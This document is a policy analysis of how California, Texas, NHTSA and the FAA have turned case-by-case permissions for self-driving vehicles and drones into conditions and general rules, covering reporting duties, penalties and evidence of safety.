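The California State Assembly paper names only two self-driving companies that the DMV had formally acted against by June 2026. One was Pony.ai, whose test vehicle hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The DMV quickly withdrew the company's permission to test without a driver. Federal investigators traced the crash to small rounding errors that made the software wrongly register that it had lost its position. The system shut down, and the vehicle hit the sign within 2.5 seconds.

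Pony.ai fixed the error and recalled the three affected vehicles, and the DMV later let it test again with a safety driver. The DMV then suspended the company a second time over problems with its test drivers. Pony.ai got that permit back too, but moved its operations out of California.

The Pony.ai case suggests that the DMV does not always wait for a serious injury. A small number of penalties could also mean companies usually obey the rules. But evidence suggests some problems went unpunished. San Francisco's transport authority complained from January 2023 about robotaxis that blocked traffic, sometimes for hours, and it believed the emergency calls it had counted were only a fraction of the total.

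The permit rules partly explain why these stoppages had so few consequences. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV's only penalties were suspending or revoking a permit. Both are severe responses to a car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes, and a regulator with no milder penalty may do nothing. The DMV could ask for a voluntary change, as it did with Cruise's fleet, but it could not require one without threatening the company's whole business.

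A second weakness of the 2018 rules was that they required less reporting to the state just as a company began to carry the most passengers. During testing, companies had to send the DMV crash reports and yearly "disengagement" reports, which describe when and why the autonomous system switched off. Once a company had a deployment permit, the DMV no longer required either report, though companies still had to report crashes to NHTSA and continued to send crash data to the DMV.

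Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and by September 2025 it was providing more than a million trips a month. Yet the DMV did not require Waymo to report how often its cars got stuck, and instead heard about stoppages from the news and social media.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic signals went dark and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the streets. Waymo updated its software afterwards, but the Assembly paper mentions no DMV penalty.

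### The rules of April 2026

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, after almost two years of drafts, hearings and public comments. On paper, they address most of these weaknesses. Some make earlier informal arrangements mandatory for every company, which makes California one of the clearer examples of codification.

#### Evidence before launch

For the first time, a company must complete a minimum number of test miles to move from one permit to the next. The minimum for cars is 50,000 miles with a test driver and another 50,000 without one, while for low-speed vehicles it is 10,000 at each stage, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). To expand to a new area, a company with a deployment permit generally has to test its cars for another 25,000 miles.

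These figures are easy to check but low. If a company drove 50,000 miles without a serious crash, it still could not rule out a true rate as high as one every 17,000 miles at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A typical American driver covers that distance in about 15 months. Waymo's California fleet averaged roughly 60,000 miles a day over the period in the Assembly's figures, so an established company could meet the requirement very quickly. Meeting the mileage rule does not show that a system is as safe as a human driver, though the rule does keep out systems that fail often.

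The company must therefore also describe its "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case has to cover topics such as cybersecurity, the safety of the AI and how the company runs its fleet. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it.

The safety case can include simulations and other evidence that a mileage count leaves out. It is also much harder to enforce, because the rules require the company to follow "relevant standards and best practices" but set no maximum crash rate. Two reviewers could disagree about whether the same safety case passes. As with Doctronic's original agreement in Utah, much depends on the judgement of the officials who read it.

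#### Reports after launch

Companies with a deployment permit must now send the DMV their crash reports in the federal format, even if the federal government cancels its own reporting requirement. Every quarter, they must also report their mileage, any serious system failures, and each time a driverless car got stuck in a traffic lane and needed a human driver to move it. For each stoppage, they must say how long it lasted and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

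The mileage figures are particularly useful because they let the DMV calculate rates. A company that reports 40 stoppages may be more reliable than one that reports ten if it drove ten times as far.

The DMV dropped the disengagement reports. During testing, companies must instead report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, so it makes sense to track hard braking. But companies with a deployment permit do not have to report it, even though their cars drive in the same traffic.

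The new rules also address the DMV's biggest problem in the Cruise case, which was getting full information about a crash. The DMV can formally request video, location data and a full account of an incident from a company, and it can act on a tip from the public or another agency. A company that ignores the request or submits misleading information can lose its permit. This makes it riskier for a company to stay silent about a crash, but the DMV still has to know enough about the crash to request the information.

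#### Traffic violations without fines

Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the car was dangerous.

Unlike a human driver's tickets, a notice does not carry a fine or count towards automatic suspension. The Assembly paper says it is unclear what the DMV will do with the notices, and points out that officers do not have to send the DMV a copy. The final text partly fixes the second problem by requiring an officer who issues a notice without stopping the car to send the DMV a copy. After a traffic stop, however, the DMV relies on the company to report its own violation.

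Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving safety, told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company. He saw some validity in the argument that counting the notices could be enough, but thought the consequences of that count were what mattered. The notices will work as a permit condition if the DMV restricts companies that receive too many, but the rules do not specify how many that is.

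#### Penalties short of suspension

The DMV can now reduce the size of a company's fleet, limit the areas, hours or weather in which it operates, or require it to put drivers back in its cars. Cruise voluntarily accepted very similar limits in August 2023, but companies can no longer refuse them.

The DMV must normally give 30 days' notice before suspending a permit, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company can ask for a hearing before the DMV's director or one of the department's own officers. After an immediate suspension, the hearing must take place within 21 days of the request, and the suspension stays in effect in the meantime.

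The new California DMV rules may make it harder to suspend a deployment permit quickly. The old rules let the DMV do so immediately if it decided that the vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation". The new rules replace this with the imminent hazard test, which seems harder to meet. A company could argue that a flaw that endangers someone once in several million miles makes its vehicles unsafe but is not an imminent hazard. The DMV could still have suspended Cruise immediately under the new rules, because misrepresenting safety information remains a separate ground for suspension.

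The new rules also set standards for how companies must respond in another power cut. Companies must answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official request. The legislature had ordered several of these changes in a 2024 law, AB 1777, after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. Outsiders can time both responses, so these limits are among the most enforceable conditions in the package.

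### Heavy trucks and the Teamsters' lawsuit

The same rules ended California's ban on self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds. California had been the only state with such a ban, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), presented the rules as both a safety measure and a way to open the market.

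Whether the package raised or lowered protection therefore depends on the vehicle. Robotaxis were already on the road, and the rules mostly add to their operators' duties. Driverless trucks were illegal, so permitting them, even under strict conditions, creates a risk that the old rule prevented.

The conditions for trucks are much stricter than those for cars. A truck company needs 500,000 test miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one before it can deploy. Its trucks may not carry hazardous materials, oversized loads or bulk liquids. They must keep to approved routes and generally stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless those roads are part of a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the restriction on local roads is meant to keep trucks from making unnecessary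 detours through residential areas.

Up to 400,000 of the miles at each stage can come from other states, if the company gives California the same reports on them. This makes the requirement much easier to meet for companies that already operate in Texas. It also means California will judge some trucks largely by how they performed on other states' roads.

In August 2026, the DMV issued its first truck testing permits, to Aurora Innovation and Kodiak AI. Both must keep a safety driver behind the wheel. Kodiak began with a handful of trucks, mostly around its office in Mountain View (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road*). Five trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year would finish the first stage in a year using California miles alone, or in about ten weeks if Kodiak could count 400,000 miles driven elsewhere.

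The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the DMV and other state agencies in Alameda County Superior Court on 5 August, days before the permits came out. The union claims that the DMV failed to study the economic effects of driverless trucks properly, as state law requires, and gave too little weight to the danger to other road users. Its petition calls the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs and asks the court to stop the DMV from enforcing them.

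The case was still open in mid-August 2026, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December. The union's claim is mainly about procedure, so a win would not show that the trucks are dangerous. The DMV might be able to do the missing analysis and adopt similar rules again. If the court struck down the whole package rather than only the truck provisions, California would also lose the new reporting duties and milder penalties for robotaxis.

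The union could bring this case because California made a general rule in public, while Utah negotiated Doctronic's terms privately. But the public process took the DMV 20 months from first draft to final rule, and the truck companies tested in other states while they waited.

### The comparison with Texas

Texas long took the opposite approach. A 2017 law let companies run vehicles with nobody inside and without a state permit if the vehicles were insured, had a recording device, and could obey traffic laws. It also stopped cities from adding their own rules.

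In 2025, the Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which since May 2026 has required companies to get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before they run driverless vehicles commercially. A company must declare in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic laws and can stop safely if the system fails, and it must have a plan for police and firefighters. The state can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

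Texas requires much less evidence than California does, with no minimum test mileage and no safety case. But its new conditions clearly added protection, because the state had previously allowed driverless vehicles without them, just as the hypothetical state with no inspection law allows elevators to run uninspected.

When California suspended Cruise, the company was also running driverless cars in Austin and Houston. Before 2025, Texas had no permit that it could take away. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension. People in Texas may therefore have benefited from California's enforcement, but only because Cruise chose to stop.

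Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in 2025, more than a year before California let it test a heavy truck even with a driver. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, a report in a trucking magazine, describes California as having lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona. This supports the complaint that strict rules delay new products, but it does not show whether the delay increased or reduced deaths.

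The crash figures are not enough to answer that question. Companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California and 237 in Texas since federal reporting began in 2021, but far more self-driving cars have operated in California. Texas had the lower crash rate only if self-driving cars there drove more than about 18 percent as many miles as those in California.

Even a reliable crash rate for each state would be hard to interpret. Many of California's miles are on crowded streets in San Francisco, while trucks in Texas mostly use freeways. The totals combine minor bumps with crashes that seriously injured people, and include crashes other drivers caused. Waymo also operates in both states with much the same technology, so any safety improvement California's rules produced would have reached Texas too.

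A better comparison would count injuries per million miles for one company's vehicles on similar roads in both states. California's quarterly reports should supply its mileage data, and Texas would have to collect the same figures. Deaths would be too rare to help for years; companies had reported only two nationwide by June 2026.

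## Do federal vehicle exemptions give regulators information they lacked?

A company that needs a federal exemption for a driverless vehicle may have to tell NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, far more about how the vehicle drives than companies that do not need one. But few companies need an exemption, and Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, does not, because its cars still have steering wheels. For most driverless cars, NHTSA relies on a 2021 order that requires companies to report crashes.

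### What the federal standards leave out

In the US, car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. The government does not approve cars before they go on sale, but federal law bans the sale of vehicles that do not meet the standards, and NHTSA can investigate a certification it doubts.

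None of these standards tests whether an automated driving system drives safely. Under federal rules, a car with such a system is legal on public roads if it meets the existing standards, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2024). A company can therefore put its software in an ordinary car without asking NHTSA, although it may need a state permit. It needs a federal exemption only if the car lacks something the standards require, such as a brake pedal.

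NHTSA grants two main kinds of exemption. A general exemption lets a company sell its vehicles or use them commercially. NHTSA must first invite public comment and find that the exemption serves the public interest and meets one of four legal grounds. One of these grounds is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. A special exemption covers uses such as research and demonstrations, and NHTSA grants it in a letter to the applicant. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), special exemptions covered more than 460 imported driverless vehicles in over 360 projects from 2016 to 2025, an average of little more than one vehicle per project.

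### Nuro's missing mirrors

Nuro designed the R2, a small electric delivery vehicle that carries no people and travels at up to 25 miles per hour. The company applied for a general exemption in October 2018 and received it in February 2020. Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA grants Nuro petition for temporary exemption* (2020) reports that it was the first such exemption for commercial use of a highly automated vehicle of this type.

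The exemption allowed the R2 to go without the usual mirrors and a standard windshield, and its rear camera did not have to meet a limit on how long the image stays on a driver's screen after reversing. The rest of the rear visibility standard still applied, according to NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle*. Nuro could build up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, or 2,500 a year, the statutory maximum for this kind of exemption.

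The exemption covered equipment such as mirrors, but its conditions mostly concerned how Nuro would operate the R2. Nuro had to report on its operations and reach out to the communities where it would deploy the vehicle, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. For these terms, NHTSA (2020) defined events such as an emergency pull-over by the driving system, a takeover by a remote operator, and an incident that compromises the vehicle's computers. No federal standard covered any of these events. If Nuro had fitted the R2 with mirrors and a windshield, the same software could have driven it without an exemption, and NHTSA would have had nothing to attach these conditions to.

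NHTSA concluded that the exemption would not make the R2 less safe, but that the public interest called for closer oversight than an exempt vehicle normally receives. This was sensible, because the driving system was much more likely to hurt someone than a missing mirror. The statute lets NHTSA set whatever terms it considers appropriate, and Nuro accepted the ones it set. Critics such as Epstein might still object that the agency used an exemption from equipment rules to regulate the driving system.

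It is harder to tell what NHTSA learned from Nuro. Community outreach informs residents, not the regulator. When NHTSA reviewed its exemption process in 2026, it cited no safety findings from Nuro's reports. It did conclude that fixed terms suit driverless vehicles poorly, because their software and the places they can drive keep changing.

### Zoox's 28 conditions

Zoox, which Amazon owns, built a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals and certified that it met the federal standards. NHTSA disputed that a vehicle without human controls could comply, and investigated the certification. In its exemption request, Zoox said it had certified the vehicles in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards.

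Zoox applied for an exemption in June 2025, and NHTSA granted it two months later. The agency then closed its investigation, because every purpose-built Zoox vehicle still on public roads was now exempt. As NHTSA read the law, the exemption legalised vehicles that should not have been on the road. But Zoox was already running them, so in practice the exemption mainly added conditions.

In its exemption letter to Zoox, NHTSA (2025) banned paid rides, limited the vehicles to listed areas, and kept them off the road in heavy rain or winds above 25 miles per hour. Zoox had to keep a trained employee on duty who could stop a vehicle remotely, and had to tell passengers about the exemption before they boarded.

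Many of the conditions required Zoox to give regulators information. Zoox had to report a crash or injury within one business day and, as soon as practicable, provide video of the whole event. The video requirement would have helped in the Cruise case, where California's regulator waited ten days for the full footage. Zoox had five business days to report a traffic citation, an unexpected lane departure, or a vehicle stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes.

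Zoox then had to report monthly on problems that fell short of a crash, including unplanned shutdowns of the driving system, unplanned help from remote staff, and connections lost for more than 15 seconds. It also had to report braking harder than 0.5 g, a loss of about 11 miles per hour every second, or a lower threshold if the vehicle's own braking limit required it. For each event, NHTSA wanted the time, location, weather, speed and software version. Zoox also had to report how far every vehicle had travelled that month.

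NHTSA could revoke the exemption at its discretion, so these specific conditions were also binding. The rule for expanding the fleet was weaker. Zoox could run only 50 exempt vehicles at a time until it had submitted a month of data, met with NHTSA and "reasonably" considered the agency's feedback. The letter set no maximum rate of crashes or stoppages. Doctronic's original agreement in Utah likewise required a review but didn't set a standard for passing it.

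The public also cannot judge all of the terms. NHTSA removed claimed business secrets from the published letter, including the whole of one condition.

### Permission to charge passengers

In July 2026, Zoox received a general exemption that lets it charge for rides, subject to state and local approval. The exemption lasts until July 2028 and lifts parts of eight standards, including those on windshield wipers, rear visibility and brakes, according to NHTSA (2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

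In March, before this decision, NHTSA (2026) asked the public to comment on the application and on the terms the agency should impose. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US safety group, objected that Zoox had not provided detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely. The group's general counsel, Peter Kurdock, said there was "no data behind the promises" (Funk and O'Neil, 2026, *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*).

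NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that Zoox's systems performed better than the waived standards require, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately". According to Carrier Management (2026), NHTSA required Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops, required remote operators to be in the United States, and kept the power to withdraw the exemption.

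Morrison and Kurdock may both be right because they were talking about different things. A vehicle can stop as quickly as the brake standard requires and still fail to recognise when it should stop. Two weeks before the exemption, NHTSA acknowledged a Zoox recall over software that might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The exemption's conditions can help NHTSA find such faults, but mostly after the vehicles are carrying passengers.

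Even a large fleet would reveal little about death rates. If Zoox ran 2,500 vehicles for 50,000 miles each in a year, they would cover 125 million miles, a distance over which ordinary traffic involves only one or two deaths. Reports of hard braking and stuck vehicles would give NHTSA many more events to study, though it would still have to work out how well they predict serious crashes.

### AV STEP and the price of joining

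NHTSA had already proposed a broader exchange of permission for information in January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office. It was called the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program, or AV STEP (ADS means automated driving system). Vehicle manufacturers, software developers and fleet operators could volunteer, according to Covington's *NHTSA Proposes New Autonomous Vehicle Program* (2025). Varnum's *NHTSA Proposes National Voluntary Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Oversight* (2025) describes separate steps for vehicles that still needed a human supervisor and those that did not.

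Participants in AV STEP would have reported data, some of it public, and undergone an independent assessment. In return, they could have obtained exemptions through a process designed for driverless vehicles. The public data and independent assessment would have addressed two weaknesses of the Zoox exemption.

NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. The agency had wanted to oversee a large share of driverless operations, but the comments suggested that few companies would join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit for most companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessors and about how the programme would fit with state rules. The National Safety Council wanted the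 programme to be mandatory.

The industry's objection shows the limits of bargaining for safety information. Companies that could already put driverless cars on the road legally had little to gain from AV STEP. Those that needed exemptions had another route by the time NHTSA withdrew the proposal, because the agency had been speeding up its existing exemption process since 2025. NHTSA cited this progress as a reason for dropping AV STEP. But the faster process has no general requirement for independent assessment, so companies can get the benefit NHTSA had planned to offer without providing much of what AV STEP would have required in return.

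### Faster exemptions and the 2026 strategy

In April 2025, NHTSA opened special exemptions to vehicles built in the United States, which allowed Zoox to qualify. Two months later, it changed how it handles general exemptions. NHTSA had seldom attached conditions to general exemptions before, and any it did attach stayed the same for the life of the vehicles.

The exemption can now place a company under continuing oversight, while a separate "operational authorization" sets the detailed limits. NHTSA issues the first authorization with the exemption and can change it later. A company might begin at low speed in one neighborhood, then ask to go faster or cover a whole city. NHTSA no longer has to predict these changes before granting the exemption, so it can decide sooner.

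This suits software that changes every few weeks and lets NHTSA respond to new dangers, but it also moves important decisions out of the public process. The law requires public comment on the application, while NHTSA does not mention any in its description of later authorisations. An authorisation could considerably expand a fleet's operations without giving the safety groups that commented on the application another chance to object.

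Individual exemptions may also become unnecessary once NHTSA finishes updating its standards, according to the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. NHTSA has proposed changing the standards on brakes, wipers and other equipment so that they no longer assume a human driver. Under the brake proposal, a driverless car would not need a pedal but would still have to stop within the same distance.

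The conditions on Zoox's software exist only because its vehicles break federal equipment standards. Removing a pedal requirement makes sense for a car that nobody drives, but if NHTSA updates those standards before the next company launches a robotaxi without a steering wheel, that company could operate without any of the monthly reports or weather limits that NHTSA imposed on Zoox in 2025.

A standard for driving performance would close this gap. NHTSA began work on one in March 2026, and in July it announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium to help. On that schedule, the research will end in about mid-2029, a year after Zoox's exemption expires. In June, the United States also voted for a global regulation on driverless vehicles that includes safety cases and monitoring after launch. It could be difficult to turn this regulation into a US standard, because federal standards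 must be objective and a safety case depends heavily on the judgement of whoever reviews it.

The Transportation Department's strategy of September 2026, *America Leads*, does not fill the gap either. The strategy, which covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030, promises the first standards for how competently automated vehicles drive, fewer regulatory barriers and easier travel between states, but it creates no binding obligations (Holland & Knight, 2026). It also plans federal rules on how driverless trucks are run, inspected and maintained, according to Lockridge's *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (2026). In its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the department complained of "years of AV policy inaction" under Biden, although NHTSA issued the crash-reporting order and proposed AV STEP in those years.

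### The order to report crashes

Before 2021, NHTSA learned about crashes involving automated driving from news reports, the police or companies that chose to tell it. Its Standing General Order then required the companies it names to report these crashes. The order covers automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems, which need a human to pay attention. It applies whether or not a vehicle has an exemption, so NHTSA does not have to offer anything in return for the reports.

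NHTSA narrowed the order, effective June 2025. Several companies no longer each have to report the same crash, and a company no longer has to file a report for a month with no crashes. NHTSA also dropped some types of crash that had seldom led to further action, and changed some deadlines. It says that most crashes the order previously covered must still be reported.

The changes are reasonable if the aim is to find defects quickly, because staff have fewer unimportant reports to read. They are less helpful for measuring safety over time, because a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 might reflect the narrower rules. Ending the monthly reports of no crashes also makes it harder to tell whether a company that files nothing had no crashes or failed to report one.

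Between June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies under the amended order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. These are NHTSA's own figures, and it might have found some of the defects anyway. Still, they are much stronger evidence of useful information than it has published for the exemptions.

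Under the order, most companies do not report how many miles their vehicles drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, says this makes it impossible to calculate a crash rate. It also says the order is unclear about which incidents count. Robotaxi companies report many minor bumps that a human driver would not, so a simple count can make their cars look more dangerous than they are.

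| | Crash-reporting order | Zoox's 2025 exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies named in the order, with or without an exemption | Zoox |
| Mileage | Not required | Monthly, for each vehicle |
| Problems short of a crash | Not required | Hard braking, remote help, lost connections and stoppages |
| Can the public see the reports? | NHTSA publishes the crash reports | The letter does not require publication |
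| Limits on driving | None | Areas, weather and, at first, fleet size |

NHTSA received much more information about each vehicle under Zoox's conditions than under the order, although the order covered far more vehicles. Its most detailed information is therefore about a company still catching up with Waymo. California's new mileage reports will help fill this gap in that state.

NHTSA could probably collect mileage nationally by adding it to the order that already requires companies to submit detailed crash reports. It plans to make that order a permanent regulation, which would be an obvious time to add mileage. The information in Zoox's reports is valuable, but an exemption is not the only way to get it. Exemption conditions also let NHTSA keep a fleet small, slow or out of bad weather while it studies the data, which a reporting order cannot do.

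### Whether NHTSA can use the reports

Zoox's monthly reports could become a lot of work for NHTSA to review. If 50 vehicles each had one reportable event a day, the agency would receive about 1,500 event descriptions a month. At the same rate, 2,500 vehicles would produce about 75,000. Zoox's commercial terms may require less detail, and software could sort the reports, but someone would still have to decide which events mattered and press the company about them.

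NHTSA found its traditional exemption process too slow for driverless vehicles, partly because staff had to keep asking applicants for more information. Clearer guidance should reduce that work. The flexible authorisations may only postpone work, because staff who spend less time writing conditions at the start will need to revise them as the fleet grows.

NHTSA can act on some information without an exemption. In spring 2025, before Zoox had any exemption, the agency closed an investigation into sudden braking by Zoox vehicles after the company recalled their software. Two collisions had injured motorcyclists, according to EVMagz. The exemption letter that August included a condition about hard braking, which may reflect this experience. If so, NHTSA used an earlier investigation to ask for better data.

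It would be a good sign if NHTSA tightened an operational authorisation because of something in a company's reports, before anyone was hurt. The examples in its 2026 notice mostly involve expanding a company's permission as the software improves, although the agency also says terms may need to change when safety issues arise.

Better information does not always give NHTSA a clear remedy. By the summer of 2026, the agency knew that driverless cars were getting in the way of police and firefighters, and it told developers in a letter that a vehicle unable to interact safely with emergency responders was a danger to the public. But the letter named no company and set no performance standard, as Holland & Knight (2026) noted in July. NHTSA asked developers to bring their solutions to a meeting and warned that it could still take enforcement action. For Zoox, the agency could instead write a limit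 into the company's next authorisation.

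## Did the conditions on drone waivers become general rules?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has twice replaced individual permissions to fly small drones with a general rule that kept many of the same conditions. It did this for ordinary daytime flights in 2016 and for night flights in 2021. It has proposed a similar rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, but had not published a final version by 3 December 2026.

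The rules for ordinary daytime and night drone flights are a precedent for how a regulator can learn from the permissions it grants. They offer little guidance on how to judge autonomous software, because a person controls the drone and has to keep it in view. Software matters more once a drone flies out of sight and has to avoid other aircraft.

### From exemptions to Part 107

US law treats a drone as an aircraft, and before 2016 the standard rules for aircraft effectively barred most businesses from flying one. A business needed an airworthiness certificate and a licensed pilot, requirements the FAA had designed for aircraft with people on board. A commercial licence took 250 hours of flight time, though the FAA acknowledged in its 2016 rule that much of a pilot's training was irrelevant to drones. Pilots also had to "see and avoid" other aircraft from inside their own, which nobody on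 the ground can do.

In Section 333 of a 2012 aviation law, Congress let the Department of Transportation allow some drones to fly before the FAA had finished writing a general rule, as long as they endangered nobody and posed no threat to national security. The department had to consider a drone's size, weight and speed, how close it would fly to airports and populated areas, and whether the operator could see it. The FAA (2019) later counted more than 6,000 exemptions for small drones.

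The general rule, known as Part 107, took effect in August 2016. It requires drones to weigh less than 55 pounds, fly no higher than 400 feet above the ground (or above a structure they stay close to) and go no faster than 100 miles per hour. The pilot or an observer must keep the drone in sight, and the drone must give way to all other aircraft. The original rule also banned flights at night and over people not involved in the flight, unless the FAA granted a waiver.

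Many of these limits came from the exemptions. The rule "largely tracks" the exemptions' conditions, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra (2016). Cooley's *FAA Releases Small "Drone" Rule* (2016) found that the rule allowed little beyond what the FAA had already been willing to allow case by case.

The biggest change was for pilots. Section 333 did not let the department relax pilot licensing, so exemption holders still needed a conventionally licensed pilot. Part 107 created a drone certificate for anyone aged 16 or over who passes a written test and a security check, at an estimated cost of $150. The limits on flying stayed much the same, but far more people could qualify to fly.

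The FAA had not enforced the exemptions well. *FAA Oversight of UAS Final Report* (2016), by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that the agency preferred educating operators to penalising them, and that its inspectors mostly responded to incidents after someone reported them. One FAA office received reports that an operator was regularly flying at night, outside the terms of its exemption, but did not pass them on to field staff. The operator could have lost its exemption for breaking this specific condition, but nobody was routinely reading the reports.

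### Night flights by waiver

The FAA banned night drone flights in 2016 because darkness makes it hard to judge how far away a drone is and which way it is moving. A single light can also appear to move when someone stares at it for several seconds. But the agency allowed flights at twilight if the drone had a warning light, and said it would consider waivers for flights after dark.

Applicants for a night waiver had to meet published criteria, which Scholl (2016) reproduced on a drone seller's website. They had to explain how the pilot would keep track of the drone's position and movement. Everyone required for the flight had to know how darkness affects eyesight. The drone had to be visible from three miles away, unless it had a system that could avoid all other aircraft.

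The waivers added more conditions. UC Drones' *Chapter 13 Waiver for Operations at Night*, a set of procedures for University of California pilots, required at least one trained observer on every flight. The university had to document the training and show the FAA the records on request. It also had to light the site well enough for the pilot and observer to identify people and obstacles on the ground.

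By the end of 2017, the FAA had received 4,837 requests to fly drones at night and granted 1,233. The requests came in at about 300 a month, and they sought permission to do much the same thing. Some companies had expected this and had asked the FAA to approve whole categories of operators or equipment at once. The agency replied that it would have to follow the law on rulemaking, which requires it to publish a draft and take public comments. It could therefore either keep processing individual requests or write a general rule.

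### The evidence for a general rule

In 2019, the FAA proposed letting trained pilots fly at night without a waiver if the drone carried a warning light. It had concluded that flights under the existing waivers were safe. It had received no reports of accidents under the 1,233 waivers, according to NDTV.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence without the number of flights. If each waiver led to 20 flights, the total would be about 25,000. Even with no accidents in that many flights, the true accident rate could be as high as about one in 8,000 flights at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Part 107 requires pilots to report serious injuries, loss of consciousness and property damage of at least $500, but not near misses or how often they fly. The inspector general's findings are also a reason to doubt that the FAA heard about every accident.

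The FAA also had evidence from the railway company BNSF, which flew a drone at night while a crewed aircraft flew in the same area. The lights made it easier for each pilot to spot the other's aircraft than it had been by day. This directly supports the lighting requirement, but it was one company's trial. The FAA pointed out that small drones stay below 400 feet, where few other aircraft fly at night.

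Air ambulance groups were not convinced, and told the FAA that night flights made up 36 percent of medical helicopter flights between 1998 and 2017 but 49 percent of the accidents. Crop-dusting pilots warned that their night-vision goggles might not show some drones' lights. The agency answered that existing limits on the use of goggles reduced this danger and that drone pilots must check for such hazards before flying. Neither group showed that drones had caused accidents at night, but the FAA lacked the flight data to show that the risk was small.

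### What the 2021 rule kept

The FAA issued the final rule in January 2021, almost two years after proposing it, partly because it first wanted to settle how drones would identify themselves electronically. By then, it had granted more than 4,000 night waivers, according to its *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021).

| Condition | Night waivers | General rule since 2021 |
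|---|---|---|
| Light visible from three miles | Required, unless the drone could avoid all other aircraft | Required, and it must flash |
| Knowledge of how darkness affects sight | Everyone required for the flight | The pilot, through a test or free training |
| Observer | Required | Optional |
| Lighting at the site | Required in the University of California's waiver | Not required |
| Method of tracking the drone | The applicant explained it to the FAA | The pilot must keep the drone in sight, but submits no plan |

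The FAA used its experience with waivers partly to decide what to leave out of the general rule. Some commenters wanted the rule to specify the colour of the lights, but the agency refused, noting that none of its waivers had done so. After reading the comments, it added a requirement that the lights flash, so the general rule is slightly stricter than the proposal on that point.

Dropping the observer was a more important change. Every night waiver had required one, according to Rupprecht Law, an aviation lawyer's site, which called the requirement "annoying". The FAA reasoned that the pilot's duty to keep the drone in sight and the other requirements were enough without an observer. The agency may be right, but the safety record came from flights with a second person watching, and it cited no comparable record for pilots working alone.

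The rule also applied to far more people than the waivers did. NDTV reported that the United States had more than 116,000 registered drone operators in 2019, roughly 94 for every night waiver. Waiver holders had written a safety plan and persuaded the FAA to accept it, so they were probably more careful than the average operator.

The rule took effect on 21 April 2021, according to the FAA's *Operations Over People General Overview*. The old night waivers expired on 17 May, and their holders had to follow the general rule or apply again. A pilot now needs a night waiver only to fly without the required light, according to the FAA's *ASHub Waiver Instructions*. The FAA took a little under five years to go from banning night flights without a waiver to allowing them under general conditions.

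The FAA proposed no new penalties with the general rule. It could already fine drone operators or act against their certificates. In 2019, the maximum fine per violation was $1,437 for an individual and $32,666 for a large company. The agency said enforcement might not be the most effective tool for inexperienced operators, and it could also use counselling and education.

### Flights over people

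The 2021 rule also allowed some flights over people, but the FAA had much less experience to draw on. By 2019, it had granted only nine waivers for such flights. It relied instead on injury research and advice from an industry committee.

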